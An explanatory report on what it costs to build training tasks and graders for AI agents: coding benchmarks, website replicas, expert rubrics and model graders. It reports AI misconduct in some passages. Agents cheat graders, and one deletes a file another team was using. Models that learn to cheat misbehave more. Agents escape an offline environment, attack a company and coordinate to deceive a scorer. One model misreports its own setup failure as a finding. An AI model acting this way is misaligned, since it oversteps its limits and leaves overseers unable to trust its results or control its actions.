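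Models differ widely in how often they take such shortcuts. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks, including coding. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports further rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, between 16.6% and 44.1% for the four open-weight models, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that had to free space in a shared store of build files deleted a large file that another team was still using.

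The tracker uses few scenarios, and its margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8%. Still, the gap between 1% and 60% is much larger than that uncertainty. It suggests that developers can reduce cheating to a low level, though the tracker does not report what they spent on better graders or other training to do it. The rates also don't measure how often the same models cheated during training, when they had many more attempts to find a loophole.

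A loophole can cause damage beyond the task that contains it. Faisal cites Anthropic research from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour. He also recounts that in July, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped from their offline environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages while they looked for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. The need for secure isolation therefore adds to the expense of graded tasks, whereas a recording of a programmer's past work doesn't require it.

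### Grading whether a maintainer would merge the change

FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, is an attempt to grade what ordinary tests leave out. As Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, explain, more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote 150 tasks from their own projects and defined what they would accept. Each task took over 40 hours. The graders combine several methods:

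- Ordinary tests check that the change works, and the project's own tools check that the code builds and follows the formatting rules.
- The agent's own tests have to fail on the old code, which proves that they can detect the bug.
- A scope check limits which files the agent may touch and how many lines it may change.
- Where solutions may reasonably differ in names or wording, a model adapts the tests to the agent's solution before running them. This deals with the narrow tests that OpenAI found.
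- A model scores readability and design against written criteria.

Some criteria are blockers, and a solution that misses any of them scores zero. One task is to write a function that prints all the warnings in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning and sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, so an ordinary test would pass. But if someone later changes where warnings go, only the first line will move, so the maintainer made this a blocker.

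Most of the 40 hours go into making such criteria hard to cheat and fair to unusual solutions. The author tries to pass with bad code, as a lazy programmer might, then writes a good solution that differs from the reference to see whether the grader wrongly rejects it. Cognition's agent, Devin, looks for further loopholes. The author also writes four solutions of different quality to check that the scores rank them correctly, and at least two people review the result. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer false positives than on SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used successor to SWE-bench Verified. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because Cognition keeps the tasks private to stop models from training on them. Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Not enough info" on its *FrontierCode 1.1* page.

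Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and 43% more blocking criteria. Many of the new criteria concern thoroughness, such as finding the same bug in neighbouring code that the request did not mention. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score at launch, 45.5%, compared with 54.6% on the previous version. Kimi K3, whose passing attempts served as training data in *Marathoner*, dropped from 44.2% to 17.7%. Larger tasks explain part of this drop, but it is also a reason for caution about training on trajectories selected only because they passed tests.

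In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's final reference solution differed from the change the maintainers had originally merged, often because review had exposed faults in unusual cases. One original change contained a security vulnerability. So the merged changes on GitHub, which serve as proof that mined tasks have a good solution, often need correction too.

### How much of the low price survives

One usable task takes anywhere from about a second to more than a working week of human work. The table below uses a rate of $50 an hour for all of this work, although leading maintainers surely cost more. The middle row assumes that three people each spend 15 minutes on every candidate task and reject 68.3% of them, the share rejected when OpenAI first screened SWE-bench.

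| Grader | Human work per usable task | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Existing tests on planted bugs (SWE-smith) | 1.4 seconds | $0.07, including model fees |
| Existing tests after human screening | 2.4 hours | $118 |
| Maintainer's criteria (FrontierCode) | Over 40 hours | Over $2,000 |

Screening alone makes a task more than twice as expensive as the $50 demonstration, and a maintainer's criteria make it at least 40 times as expensive. Paying experts also doesn't guarantee a usable task. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that more than 50 DeepSeek engineers supplied about 200 challenging tasks with written scoring rubrics, and that only 30 passed quality checks. This 15% yield is about the same as Nebius got from its automatic installation and testing.

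FrontierCode and DeepSeek's 30 tasks are meant for measuring models, which requires more accuracy than training does. A few unfair tasks in a training set of 20,000 may do little harm, and Shen and colleagues found that checking trajectories more strictly hardly helped a model trained by SFT. Grading errors do more harm in RL, because RL searches for whatever behavior the grader rewards. Developers who use RL therefore have more reason to pay for good graders than those who only filter demonstrations.

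Reusing a task can bring the price per attempt back down, but only for some kinds of training. Yang and colleagues used at most three trajectories from any one task because repeated solutions to easy tasks made their model worse. At that limit, a $2,000 task costs $667 per trajectory, and recording a maintainer doing the work would be cheaper unless the work took more than 13 hours. RL can use hundreds of rollouts from the same task while the pass rate stays in the middle range, which reduces the grader's cost to a few dollars per rollout.

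Developers could also spread the cost over many tasks in one repository. Formatting rules, limits on the size of a change and the requirement that new tests fail on old code need little adjustment between tasks. If a maintainer spent 40 hours writing general criteria for a project and developers used them for 390 tasks, roughly SWE-smith's average per repository, the cost would be about $5 per task. Such a list could not include the blocker in the warnings task, because it depends on how that particular function might change later. Developers can therefore keep most of the low price for standards that a whole project shares, but very little of it for judgements that a maintainer has to make separately for each change.

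## Website replicas and commissioned office tasks

To train an agent for office work or online shopping, developers usually have to pay for the software as well as the grader. A holiday-rental site does not publish its code or tests that check whether someone booked the right apartment. Developers buy replicas because thousands of attempts on the live site would create real bookings, prices would change between attempts, and the owner might object. According to Barber and Denain, Amazon has sued Perplexity, an AI search company, over its shopping agent, and blocks most AI agents from its site.

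### How a replica works

*RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes companies that hire overseas developers to copy the interface of sites such as DoorDash and Uber Eats, then sell the copies to AI laboratories. A replica also needs a database of invented restaurants, menus and customers, and enough code for searches and orders to work as they do on the real site. Vendors often deliver the replica as a container, a software package that runs the same way on any machine. A connecting program turns the agent's commands, such as a click at certain coordinates, into actions in the replica and sends back the result.

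Each attempt can start in a fresh copy of the container with the same data. When the attempt ends, the developer discards that copy and every change the agent made in it, such as placing orders or deleting files. RL depends on this reset because it compares several attempts at one task, and the comparison is fair only if they all start in the same state. The copies can also run at the same time. Kourabi and Patel report that some laboratories can run more than 10,000 coding environments at once.

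The simplest graders check an answer. One of Barber and Denain's examples is a replica of Airbnb in which the agent has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates. The vendor wrote the listings, so a program can work out the right answer before any agent tries. Another example is a copy of the Bloomberg terminal, which traders use to look up financial data. The agent has to report the compound annual growth rate of several companies over five years. If a company's revenue rises from *V*<sub>0</sub> to *V*<sub>5</sub>, the rate is

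$$\left(\frac{V_5}{V_0}\right)^{1/5}-1,$$

so growth from $100 million to $161 million gives 10%.

When a task requires changing something, the grader has to inspect the final state of the replica. If the agent is supposed to book the cheapest apartment, the database should contain one new booking, with the right listing and dates, and no other changes. Without the last condition, an agent could pass by booking every apartment. Checking the state also makes it harder to pass by guessing. An agent that only has to give an answer can pick one of five plausible listings at random and be right 20% of the time.

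Barber and Denain say one such replica might support hundreds of tasks, because each new task needs only an instruction, a check and perhaps some different starting data. Twenty cities and ten sets of dates give 200 versions of the apartment search. The model would learn much the same thing from all of them, so a useful collection also needs tasks that involve cancellations, refunds and messages to hosts. Interviewees wanted tasks that draw on common skills but vary in difficulty, so that as the model improves, it can start to solve tasks it always failed at first.

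Vendors can also combine replicas, such as copies of Slack (a workplace chat program), a browser and a code editor. When the agent is halfway through writing a feature, a simulated colleague can then ask for a different one.

### What replicas and tasks cost

Most of the public prices come from Barber and Denain, who spoke to nine people and received written answers from nine others. Four more people checked the findings. The price of a simple replica comes from Kourabi and Patel, who mention OpenAI as a buyer of such replicas.

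| Purchase | Price | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Simple replica of a website | About $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel's reporting |
| Close copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 | One interviewee |
| Most tasks | $200–$2,000 each | Several interviewees |
| Especially complex software engineering task | Up to $20,000, but rarely | Interviews, including one founder |
| Exclusive rights | Four to five times the non-exclusive price | Two founders, independently |
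| Whole contract | Often six to seven figures a quarter | A founder and a researcher at a newer laboratory |

The range for ordinary tasks is the most reliable of these figures, since a founder who sells tasks and a researcher at a laboratory both gave it. The price of the Slack copy is the least reliable. The researcher had seen contracts of $300,000 to $500,000, but the founder said contracts often reached seven figures a quarter or more. These prices date from around the start of 2026, and private contracts may have changed since.

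For a simple site, the tasks cost more than the software. A $20,000 replica used for 200 tasks adds $100 per task, while the tasks cost $200 to $2,000 each. A $300,000 replica would add $1,500 per task, so the buyer has more reason to commission many tasks for it. However, vendors often sell environments and tasks together, so some of the quoted task prices may already include the software.

A vendor's extra charge for exclusivity is about what it would lose by turning other customers away. According to *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (Shao, 2026), four of the five leading US developers of closed models are paying customers of Halluminate, a startup that builds environments for financial work. Such a company would need to charge roughly four times its usual price to sell to only one of them. Exclusivity also gives the buyer secrecy, since a laboratory's purchases can reveal which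 skills it is trying to improve.

### Why good tasks are hard to produce in quantity

A researcher at one laboratory complained to Barber and Denain that many vendors have an AI model quickly write "a buggy website which isn't useful". Suppose the date filter in the Airbnb replica has no effect. An agent that sets the dates and picks the cheapest result may fail because the apartment is already taken, while an agent that ignores the filter and checks every listing's calendar passes. RL then teaches the model to avoid a feature that works on the real site. If the booking button is broken instead, every attempt at a booking task fails and the model learns nothing. OpenCUA avoided this problem because its annotators worked in real programs.

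Bad tasks also waste computing. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by Mechanize, which sells environments for software engineering, that RL uses about $2,400 of compute per task. If a task costs *p* to buy and *c* to train on, and a share *y* of the purchased tasks are sound, each sound task costs

$$\frac{p+c}{y}.$$

Suppose half of the $200 tasks are sound, compared with 90% of the $2,000 ones. Including $2,400 of compute per task, each sound task costs $5,200 from the cheaper batch and about $4,900 from the more expensive one. Mechanize benefits from this argument, and a developer who spots a bad task early will not spend the full $2,400 on it. Still, with compute at this price, paying ten times as much for a task raises the total cost by only about 70%.

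Much of the price covers the time of experts, who design the task, write the expected solution and specify how to score attempts. About 20% of contractors at the data company Labelbox earn more than $90 an hour, according to the news site ForkLog, which cites the company. At $90 an hour, $200 buys a little over two hours of work and $2,000 buys about 22, before the vendor's own costs. A demanding task can easily require that much work. In one task from Halluminate's benchmark, an agent has to revise a contract document using 160 files, 21 emails and four sets of meeting notes, following the latest instructions while leaving other provisions alone. The best of seven leading models averaged 51% on the benchmark's 88 tasks.

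Experts are not especially scarce. According to Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI laboratories, has more than five million in its network. One founder told Barber and Denain that "managing them and doing quality control is hard", and that the main bottleneck was maintaining quality while growing. Another said this limited their company's revenue.

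Someone has to check that contractors haven't had a chatbot write the tasks they are paid to write. When a model fails every attempt at a task, the task may be very hard or impossible, and a second expert can help find out which by trying to solve it without seeing the solution. Graders need many rounds of testing for loopholes, as they do in coding. A vendor that doubles its output needs twice as much of this checking, from people who understand both the profession and how models fail. Interviewees found such supervisors hard to recruit.

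The work also has to become harder as models improve. Jerry Wu, Halluminate's chief executive, estimates that its environments must double in complexity every six to eight months to remain useful for training the best models. Over two years, that would make them eight to 16 times as complex. Wu has a commercial interest in this claim, because it implies that customers must keep buying. But Kourabi and Patel describe website replicas as one-time purchases that developers reuse for later models. Both accounts could be true if the replicas stay useful for longer than the tasks do.

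Some vendors try to make their environments more realistic by starting from real records. The Paris company OOAK says it pays businesses $50,000 to $1 million for access to emails, chats and project files (Shao, 2026, *Startup Ooak says it tops $100m in annualized revenue*). It links each action to its outcome, such as an inventory order to the record showing whether the goods reached the warehouse. OOAK's software replaces each person's name with the same substitute throughout, its staff review the result, and the business must approve the release. Meta's recording programme had no comparable check on what it captured, but OOAK's checks add to the cost of every dataset.

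### How much developers buy

OpenAI has bought hundreds of website replicas to develop ChatGPT Agent, according to Kourabi and Patel. At $20,000 each, even 900 replicas would cost $18 million. ForkLog reports, without naming a source, that OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion on experts and RL environments combined in 2025, rising to $8 billion by 2030. If that is roughly right, simple replicas are a very small part of the total.

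Anthropic's spending is less certain. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report by The Information that the company had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year, which is weaker evidence than a budget or a signed contract. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* estimates that Anthropic was spending tens of millions of dollars a year with vendors of coding and computer-use environments, and that this would grow three to five times into 2026. Even $90 million growing fivefold would reach only $450 million. Dina (2026), in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*, reports that Wing VC invested in Bespoke Labs, an environment company. An investor is more likely to exaggerate the market than understate it, so the lower figure deserves some weight. Work by Anthropic's own staff could account for part of the difference.

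Sales figures from 2026 show rapid growth. The Information's *‘Reinforcement Learning Gym’ Startup, Buoyed by Labs’ Appetite For Training Data* cites one unnamed source as saying that Fleet's annualised revenue rose from $1 million late in one year to more than $60 million the next. The research firm Sacra gives an end-of-October estimate for Mercor, which mainly supplies experts.

| Vendor | Main product | Annualised revenue | Calculation |
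|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet | Copies of programs such as Salesforce and Excel | Over $60 million | Latest quarter times four |
| Halluminate | Environments for finance | Tens of millions of dollars | Quarterly revenue from completed, paid work |
| OOAK | Licensed company records and office environments | Over $100 million | Average of two months |
| Mercor | Experts' work, with some environments | About $3 billion | Sacra's estimate of gross revenue |

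Annualised figures are accurate only if a recent good period continues for a year. That is a risky assumption for OOAK, which had three employees in June. Mercor's actual gross revenue for the first half of 2026 was $614 million. About 91% of it came from AI model developers, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*.

Developers thus appear to spend far more on experts than on specialist environment companies, but the two markets overlap. Experts write tasks and rubrics for environments. Mercor bought Deeptune, which had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications. Scale AI said in February that nearly half of its new data-training projects involved RL environments.

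Computing costs much more than either. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Barber and Denain give a projection of about $19 billion for research and development alone. Their figure for 2025 is about half that, which is still more than nine times the $1 billion that ForkLog reports for experts and environments. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI. The $1 billion it discussed is about a quarter of that, and would be a smaller share of its 2026 compute if spending has grown.

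### Why pay so much for a task?

Developers evidently expect this training to work, although the public evidence on replicas specifically is indirect. Kourabi and Patel say that for 18 months OpenAI's improvements came from RL and other post-training, while the base model stayed the same. They also believe that purchased environments contributed greatly to two Chinese models, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. But OpenAI's training included a lot of mathematics and code, so its progress does not show how much agents gained from practising on copied websites.

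The essay *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* argues that this spending is a sign of weakness, because a model able to learn on the job, as people do, would not need separate training in each program. It concludes that laboratories buying such training must expect their models to remain poor at learning on the job. The essay partly accepts the reply that teaching a model to use a browser once, for all its copies, is more efficient than having each copy learn separately, but answers that most jobs also depend on knowledge specific to one company. If models become better at applying what they learn to related work, laboratories may need to buy fewer examples of that work, as Shao notes in the article on OOAK.

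The price is more puzzling compared with that of human demonstrations. A commissioned task costs $200 to $2,000, about 140 to 1,400 times as much as an OpenCUA recording with model-written reasoning, and the model may never complete it. For $1 billion, Anthropic could buy about 700 million recordings at OpenCUA's price. Making them at OpenCUA's pace would take about 70 million hours, or a year of full-time work for some 35,000 people.

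Part of the gap reflects the difficulty of the work. OpenCUA paid about $8.84 an hour, mostly for everyday tasks, and a recording would also be expensive if an expert who charges $90 an hour spent a day on a contract. Laboratories still buy experts' examples. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who describes billions of dollars going to doctors and people with PhDs for questions, example answers and reasoning, which models then learn by behavioural cloning (per-step imitation). But a recording provides one trajectory, while a task can provide a new one with each successful attempt, so the comparison also depends on how many successes a developer gets from each task.

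## Research and professional tasks that no program can fully grade

Drafting a contract or replicating a scientific result can take an expert days, and no program can fully decide whether the work is good enough. This makes both demonstrations and rewards expensive. Recording a demonstration means paying a highly paid expert for those days. Rewarding an agent's work requires an expert to write down what good work looks like, and then a person or a model to check every attempt against that description.

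### Recording days of expert work

In October 2026, recruiters advertised up to $120 an hour for software engineers, $170 for condensed matter physicists and $400 for attorneys to help train AI, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. Most contractors earn far less in a day than these rates suggest. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each, although many probably work only a few hours.

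An eight-hour research demonstration costs $960 at $120 an hour and $1,360 at $170. At the lower rate, it costs about 1,100 times as much as one of OpenCUA's $0.88 recordings, because the work takes 80 times as long and pays nearly 14 times as much per hour.

METR has collected human attempts at long tasks to compare people with AI agents rather than to train models. For RE-Bench, a 2024 set of seven open-ended problems in machine learning research, 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. For HCAST, a 2025 set of 189 mostly software tasks, skilled people made 563 attempts that took more than 1,500 hours in total. The table shows what such work would cost at the rates advertised in 2026, not what METR paid.

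| Recorded work | Hours | At $120 an hour | At $170 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One eight-hour research attempt | 8 | $960 | $1,360 |
| All RE-Bench attempts | 568 | $68,000 | $97,000 |
| All HCAST attempts | Over 1,500 | Over $180,000 | Over $255,000 |

A large developer could afford these amounts, but they buy few demonstrations. *Marathoner* trained its model on 40,820 successful attempts. That many eight-hour demonstrations would cost about $39 million at $120 an hour and take more than 160 years of full-time work.

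Even a long and expensive recording may not show the task completed. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, asked eight people who had or were studying for doctorates in machine learning to replicate recent research papers. Each of four papers received three independent attempts, and only the best of the three continued after a week. On three of the papers, the best attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours. At $120 an hour, each of those attempts would cost up to $5,760 in wages, not counting the two attempts at the same paper that stopped early. The actual cost might be lower, since the 48 hours include time when experiments ran unattended.

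The participants could also use assistants such as ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, so recordings of their work would partly show the work of AI models, as recent recordings of programmers would.

### Splitting a research paper into criteria

RE-Bench gives agents a scoring function for most of its tasks, so they can measure their own progress. Starace and colleagues wanted to test a wider range of research work that no such function could capture. They chose 20 papers from a leading machine learning conference. The agent receives a paper with some clarifications from its authors and has to write all the code from scratch, without looking at the original. It also has to supply a script that runs the experiments. The benchmark runs this script on a fresh machine to help distinguish real results from numbers the agent typed in.

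A rubric for each paper breaks the replication into a tree of criteria. The top criterion is that the agent has reproduced the paper's main contributions. The next level lists those contributions, and lower levels are more specific. The splitting stops when an expert who knows the paper could check a criterion in less than 15 minutes. The 20 trees end in 8,316 such criteria, or about 416 per paper.

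Each final criterion is either met or not, and belongs to one of three types. In the rubric for a paper on predicting which examples a model will forget, for instance:

- A code criterion asks whether the agent has written code to generate a model's predictions and grade them.
- An execution criterion asks whether the agent has run a simplified version of the forecasting method in every setup and recorded the scores.
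- A result criterion asks whether those scores show that the simplification makes the forecasts worse.

Every branch has a weight for its importance, and the score of a branch *v* is the weighted average of the scores of the branches *c* directly below it:

$$s(v)=\frac{\sum_c w_c\,s(c)}{\sum_c w_c}.$$

Suppose the three criteria above form one branch and have weights of 1, 1 and 2. An agent that writes and runs the code but gets a different result scores 50% on the branch. If the branch counts for a fifth of the paper's total score, this adds 10 percentage points. Partial credit matters for RL because a grader that gave credit only for perfect replications would give every attempt zero.

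Writing the rubrics was the slowest part of the project. Each one took an expert several full days of work, spread over several weeks from first reading to final approval, with help from one of the paper's authors. At $120 an hour, a rubric that took five eight-hour days would cost $4,800, as much as five eight-hour demonstrations. Hiring more people would not easily speed this up, because Starace and colleagues found it hard to train others to write rubrics of the quality they wanted.

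### Paying for every grade

An expert needs tens of hours to grade one replication attempt against such a rubric. Twenty hours at $120 an hour would cost $2,400, so RL with human graders would be very expensive. Starace and colleagues therefore used OpenAI's o3-mini as the grader. For each criterion, they gave it the paper, the rubric and the ten most relevant files from the attempt, and it judged whether the attempt met the criterion. The model processed much of this material hundreds of times, so grading one attempt took about 50 million input tokens and cost $66.

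To test the model grader, people graded partial replications of five papers by hand. The model's verdicts matched theirs on 83% of criteria, compared with 48% for random guessing. The larger o1 model matched them on 84% but cost $830 per attempt, while GPT-4o-mini matched them on 63% and cost $8. Random errors would mostly cancel out over 416 criteria, but RL would teach a model to exploit consistent ones. Starace and colleagues did not test their grader on attempts designed to fool it, which they leave to future work.

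Developers can save money by grading less of the work. A version of PaperBench that grades only the code, without running it, reduces the cost of grading to about $10. But o1's scores on this version were only weakly correlated with its scores on the full benchmark (0.48, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

The attempts themselves were also expensive. Running o1 for 12 hours on one paper cost about $400, so a graded attempt cost $466. A group of 16 for RL would have cost about $7,500, more than the $5,760 for one 48-hour human attempt. These prices are from early 2025, and many newer models have since surpassed o1, but expensive experiments remain a problem even when the result is easy to measure. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked recent models to invent a training technique as good as one from a paper the models had never seen. The models' best attempts achieved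 at most 15% of that technique's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of processor time.

Each further attempt at a research task may cost hundreds or thousands of dollars, so reusing the task saves much less than it does in coding.

### What an expert's judgement costs in other professions

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark gives the best public figures for ordinary professional work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and finance. Experts with an average of 14 years' experience created the tasks. Each task contains a request, often with reference files, and an expert's finished work, such as a spreadsheet or a set of slides. Human reviewers checked each task an average of five times.

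Experts take an average of 404 minutes to complete each of the 220 tasks that OpenAI released. Patwardhan and colleagues use median US wages to value that time at $361, or about $54 an hour. They acknowledge that this probably understates what such experienced people charge. At $120 an hour, the same work would cost about $808.

GDPval mainly graded work by showing experts unlabelled pieces of work for the same task and asking which was better. Reviewing a model's work took 109 minutes on average and cost $86. Doing a GDPval task takes 3.7 times as long as reviewing a model's work on it. The gap was larger for Llama 2's short answers, where the earlier estimate was that writing one took about six times as long as reading two.

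This advantage soon disappears when a developer needs many grades. OpenAI collected nine comparisons for each of the 220 tasks to evaluate one model, or 1,980 in all. The reported average was more than an hour per comparison, so the full set would take more than 1,980 hours, while doing all 220 tasks once would take only about 1,480. RL needs far more grades than an evaluation, so hiring people to judge every attempt would soon cost more than hiring them to demonstrate every task.

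OpenAI also trained a model to make these comparisons. It agreed with human experts 66% of the time, nearly as often as the experts agreed with one another (71%), but OpenAI does not consider it a full substitute for them. A report from RAND, a US research organisation, likewise finds that existing model graders are biased and depart from experts' judgements, particularly in specialised scientific fields. Spending more cannot easily resolve disagreement among the experts themselves, because a developer still has to decide whose judgement the model should learn.

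### How data companies commission rubrics

AI laboratories often hire doctors, lawyers and finance workers through companies such as Mercor, Surge and Handshake to write tasks, solutions and rubrics, and sometimes to grade a model's answers. Kourabi and Patel report that people still wrote most rubrics in January 2026, although some companies were trying to automate the work.

*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 feature on the news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), is based on interviews with more than 30 workers. In it, a former marketing writer recalls a Mercor project on which several hundred people invented questions that a user might ask a chatbot. They wrote an ideal answer to each question, then a detailed list of what made it ideal. Each task took several hours, and other workers checked the result.

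Some projects require much more preparation. A team of lawyers, bankers or consultants acts out a piece of business, such as a mining company's decision on whether to build data centres, and produces a hundred or more emails, meeting notes and forecasts. A second team uses this material to write tasks that a current model fails, along with rubrics and ideal answers. One team is called "Management Consulting World No. 133", so there may be more than a hundred of these imaginary companies.

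Tasks that the model fails are harder to write, and the workers said their deadlines got shorter as projects went on. One retail expert had eight hours per task at first, then five, then three and a half. To keep up, she turned off the software that tracked her time and asked two chatbots how to make her task harder for a model. Another worker turned off the timer and kept working unpaid, so the recorded hours understate how long some tasks took. Mercor forbids its contractors from using AI because it sells human expertise, but low pay and short deadlines make AI more tempting, so some of the work that developers buy as expert judgement may come from a chatbot.

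### A demonstration on the way to a rubric

An expert often has to do a task before writing a rubric for it, because the difficulties only become clear during the work. Suppose a lawyer takes eight hours to draft a contract and four more to write criteria for judging other drafts. At $400 an hour, the rubric costs $4,800, of which $3,200 pays for drafting the contract, which is itself a demonstration. Recording the lawyer's screen during those eight hours would capture the whole trajectory at almost no extra cost.

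A grader that includes an expert demonstration costs at least as much as that demonstration, and it saves money only if it is reused. A developer that buys such graders for professional work could also have a human demonstration of every task, so the price of recording people is not by itself a reason to give up imitation there.

But the by-product is often incomplete, because projects usually require only the finished answer, not the steps that led to it. According to 凤凰网, some workers must explain how they reached the answer, but in the voice of a chatbot thinking aloud. Someone who already knows the answer can easily leave out the false starts, and DeepSeek says human solutions do omit them. Mercor's contractors install software that monitors everything they do on the computer. This software could supply the missing steps, but the workers describe it only as a way to check their hours.

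Some rubrics need no new demonstration because the work already exists. The researchers who helped with PaperBench had finished their research before anyone wrote the criteria. GDPval's tasks come from work that professionals had already produced. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* describes another benchmark that grades models against what a freelancer delivered. By contrast, investment banking analysts, consultants and lawyers wrote the tasks in the APEX-Agents benchmark from scratch.

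There is less evidence that developers buy real past work for training. The startup OOAK, described in the previous section, pays businesses for their records. Kourabi and Patel, two industry analysts, believe that buyers acquire some defunct startups just for their private code, which they can turn into coding tasks, but they name no particular deal. Like a merged change on GitHub, a finished contract or analysis rarely shows how its author arrived at it, so it is more useful for building graders than for step-by-step imitation. Confidentiality also limits the supply, since much of a lawyer's or banker's best work contains clients' information.

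### Training on rubric scores

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, a paper from Scale AI, tested whether a model can learn from rubrics through RL. They used about 20,000 medical questions and a similar number of science questions. For each one, a stronger model read a reference answer and wrote a rubric of seven to 20 criteria, labelled as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. One version of the reward adds up the weights of the criteria that an answer meets:

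$$r=\frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

Here *c<sub>j</sub>* is 1 if the answer meets criterion *j* and 0 if not, and *w<sub>j</sub>* is 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. Suppose a rubric has two essential criteria, one important, one optional and one pitfall to avoid. An answer that meets both essential criteria and avoids the pitfall, but misses the other two, scores 2.9/3.9, or about 0.74. In the other version, a model reads all the criteria and gives a single score from 1 to 10. This second version worked better overall, perhaps because fixed weights suit some questions poorly.

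The student was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. It wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini scored them. Training used DeepSeek's method of comparing answers to the same question.

The most useful experiment, by Gunjal and colleagues, compared ways of using expert material. It used HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors. They trained on about 3,500 of these conversations and tested on another 1,000. All the RL versions with rubrics in this table used the single score.

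| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| SFT on experts' answers | 20.4% |
| RL, with a model scoring answers without guidance | 23.9% |
| RL, with a model comparing answers to a reference answer | 31.7% |
| RL on model-written rubrics, without reference answers | 32.0% |
| RL on doctors' rubrics | 34.8% |
| RL on model-written rubrics, with reference answers | 35.9% |

Imitating experts' answers gave the worst result, but rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers worked about as well as the doctors' own. If this holds more widely, a developer could pay an expert for a good answer and have a model turn it into a grader for a few cents. Expert demonstrations would then be more useful for grading than for imitation.

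The comparison is probably biased towards RL, though. HealthBench scores answers with the same kind of rubric that RL used as a reward, and GPT-4o-mini was the grader in both training and testing, so the student may have partly learned to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. An expert writing a good answer does not try to satisfy every item on a list. The experiment also tested a small model on single written answers, so it gives little evidence about work that takes days.

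Rubrics written for each question did better than a fixed list of general criteria, such as whether an answer is concise and correct. Because each of these rubrics covers a single question, developers are limited in how far they can spread its cost, as they are with a maintainer's criteria for a single code change.

Rubrics and automatic checks can also work together. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of research on rubrics, describes experiments in which using automatic checks for questions with a fixed answer and rubric scores for open-ended ones did better than using either alone. Other researchers used rubrics in mathematics to penalise bad reasoning that happened to reach the right answer.

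### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Rubric scores can rise without the work becoming good enough to use. Epoch AI tested this by giving models tasks that its own employees do, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles, and judging the results by the standards it applies to staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), published in October, reports the first round, in which the best two of six models met 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised every result from those two models if a person had submitted it.

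The models did better on well-defined tasks than on those that required judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on response length that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models instead of a mistake in its own setup. It would have earned full marks under a rubric that checked only whether the experiment ran and the report contained a main finding.

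*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported on six newer models, whose work was graded by hand. No model met the standard for employees on any task, but two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings.

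These results look worse than those on GDPval, where GPT-5.2 had matched or beaten human experts 71% of the time by January, according to Kourabi and Patel. Part of the reason may be that GDPval gives the model exact instructions and all the files. When Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the instructions to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. Epoch's tasks require models to find much of that context. The standards also differ, since a model can beat one expert's work in a comparison and still make a mistake that an employer would not accept.

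Epoch's tests show a weakness in averaging rubric criteria. An attempt that meets 82% of them would get a reward of about 0.82 in RL, even if missing the other 18% made it unusable. Developers could give such attempts zero, as FrontierCode does when a code change misses a blocking criterion, but an expert would then have to decide which criteria are essential for each task. The tests do not show that training on rubrics fails, because the developers have not published how much of it these models received.

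Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. This is a serious problem for developers who use models as graders. If a grader has the same biases as the model being trained, RL will reinforce their shared faults, and an expert's better demonstration may score lower than the model's own attempt.

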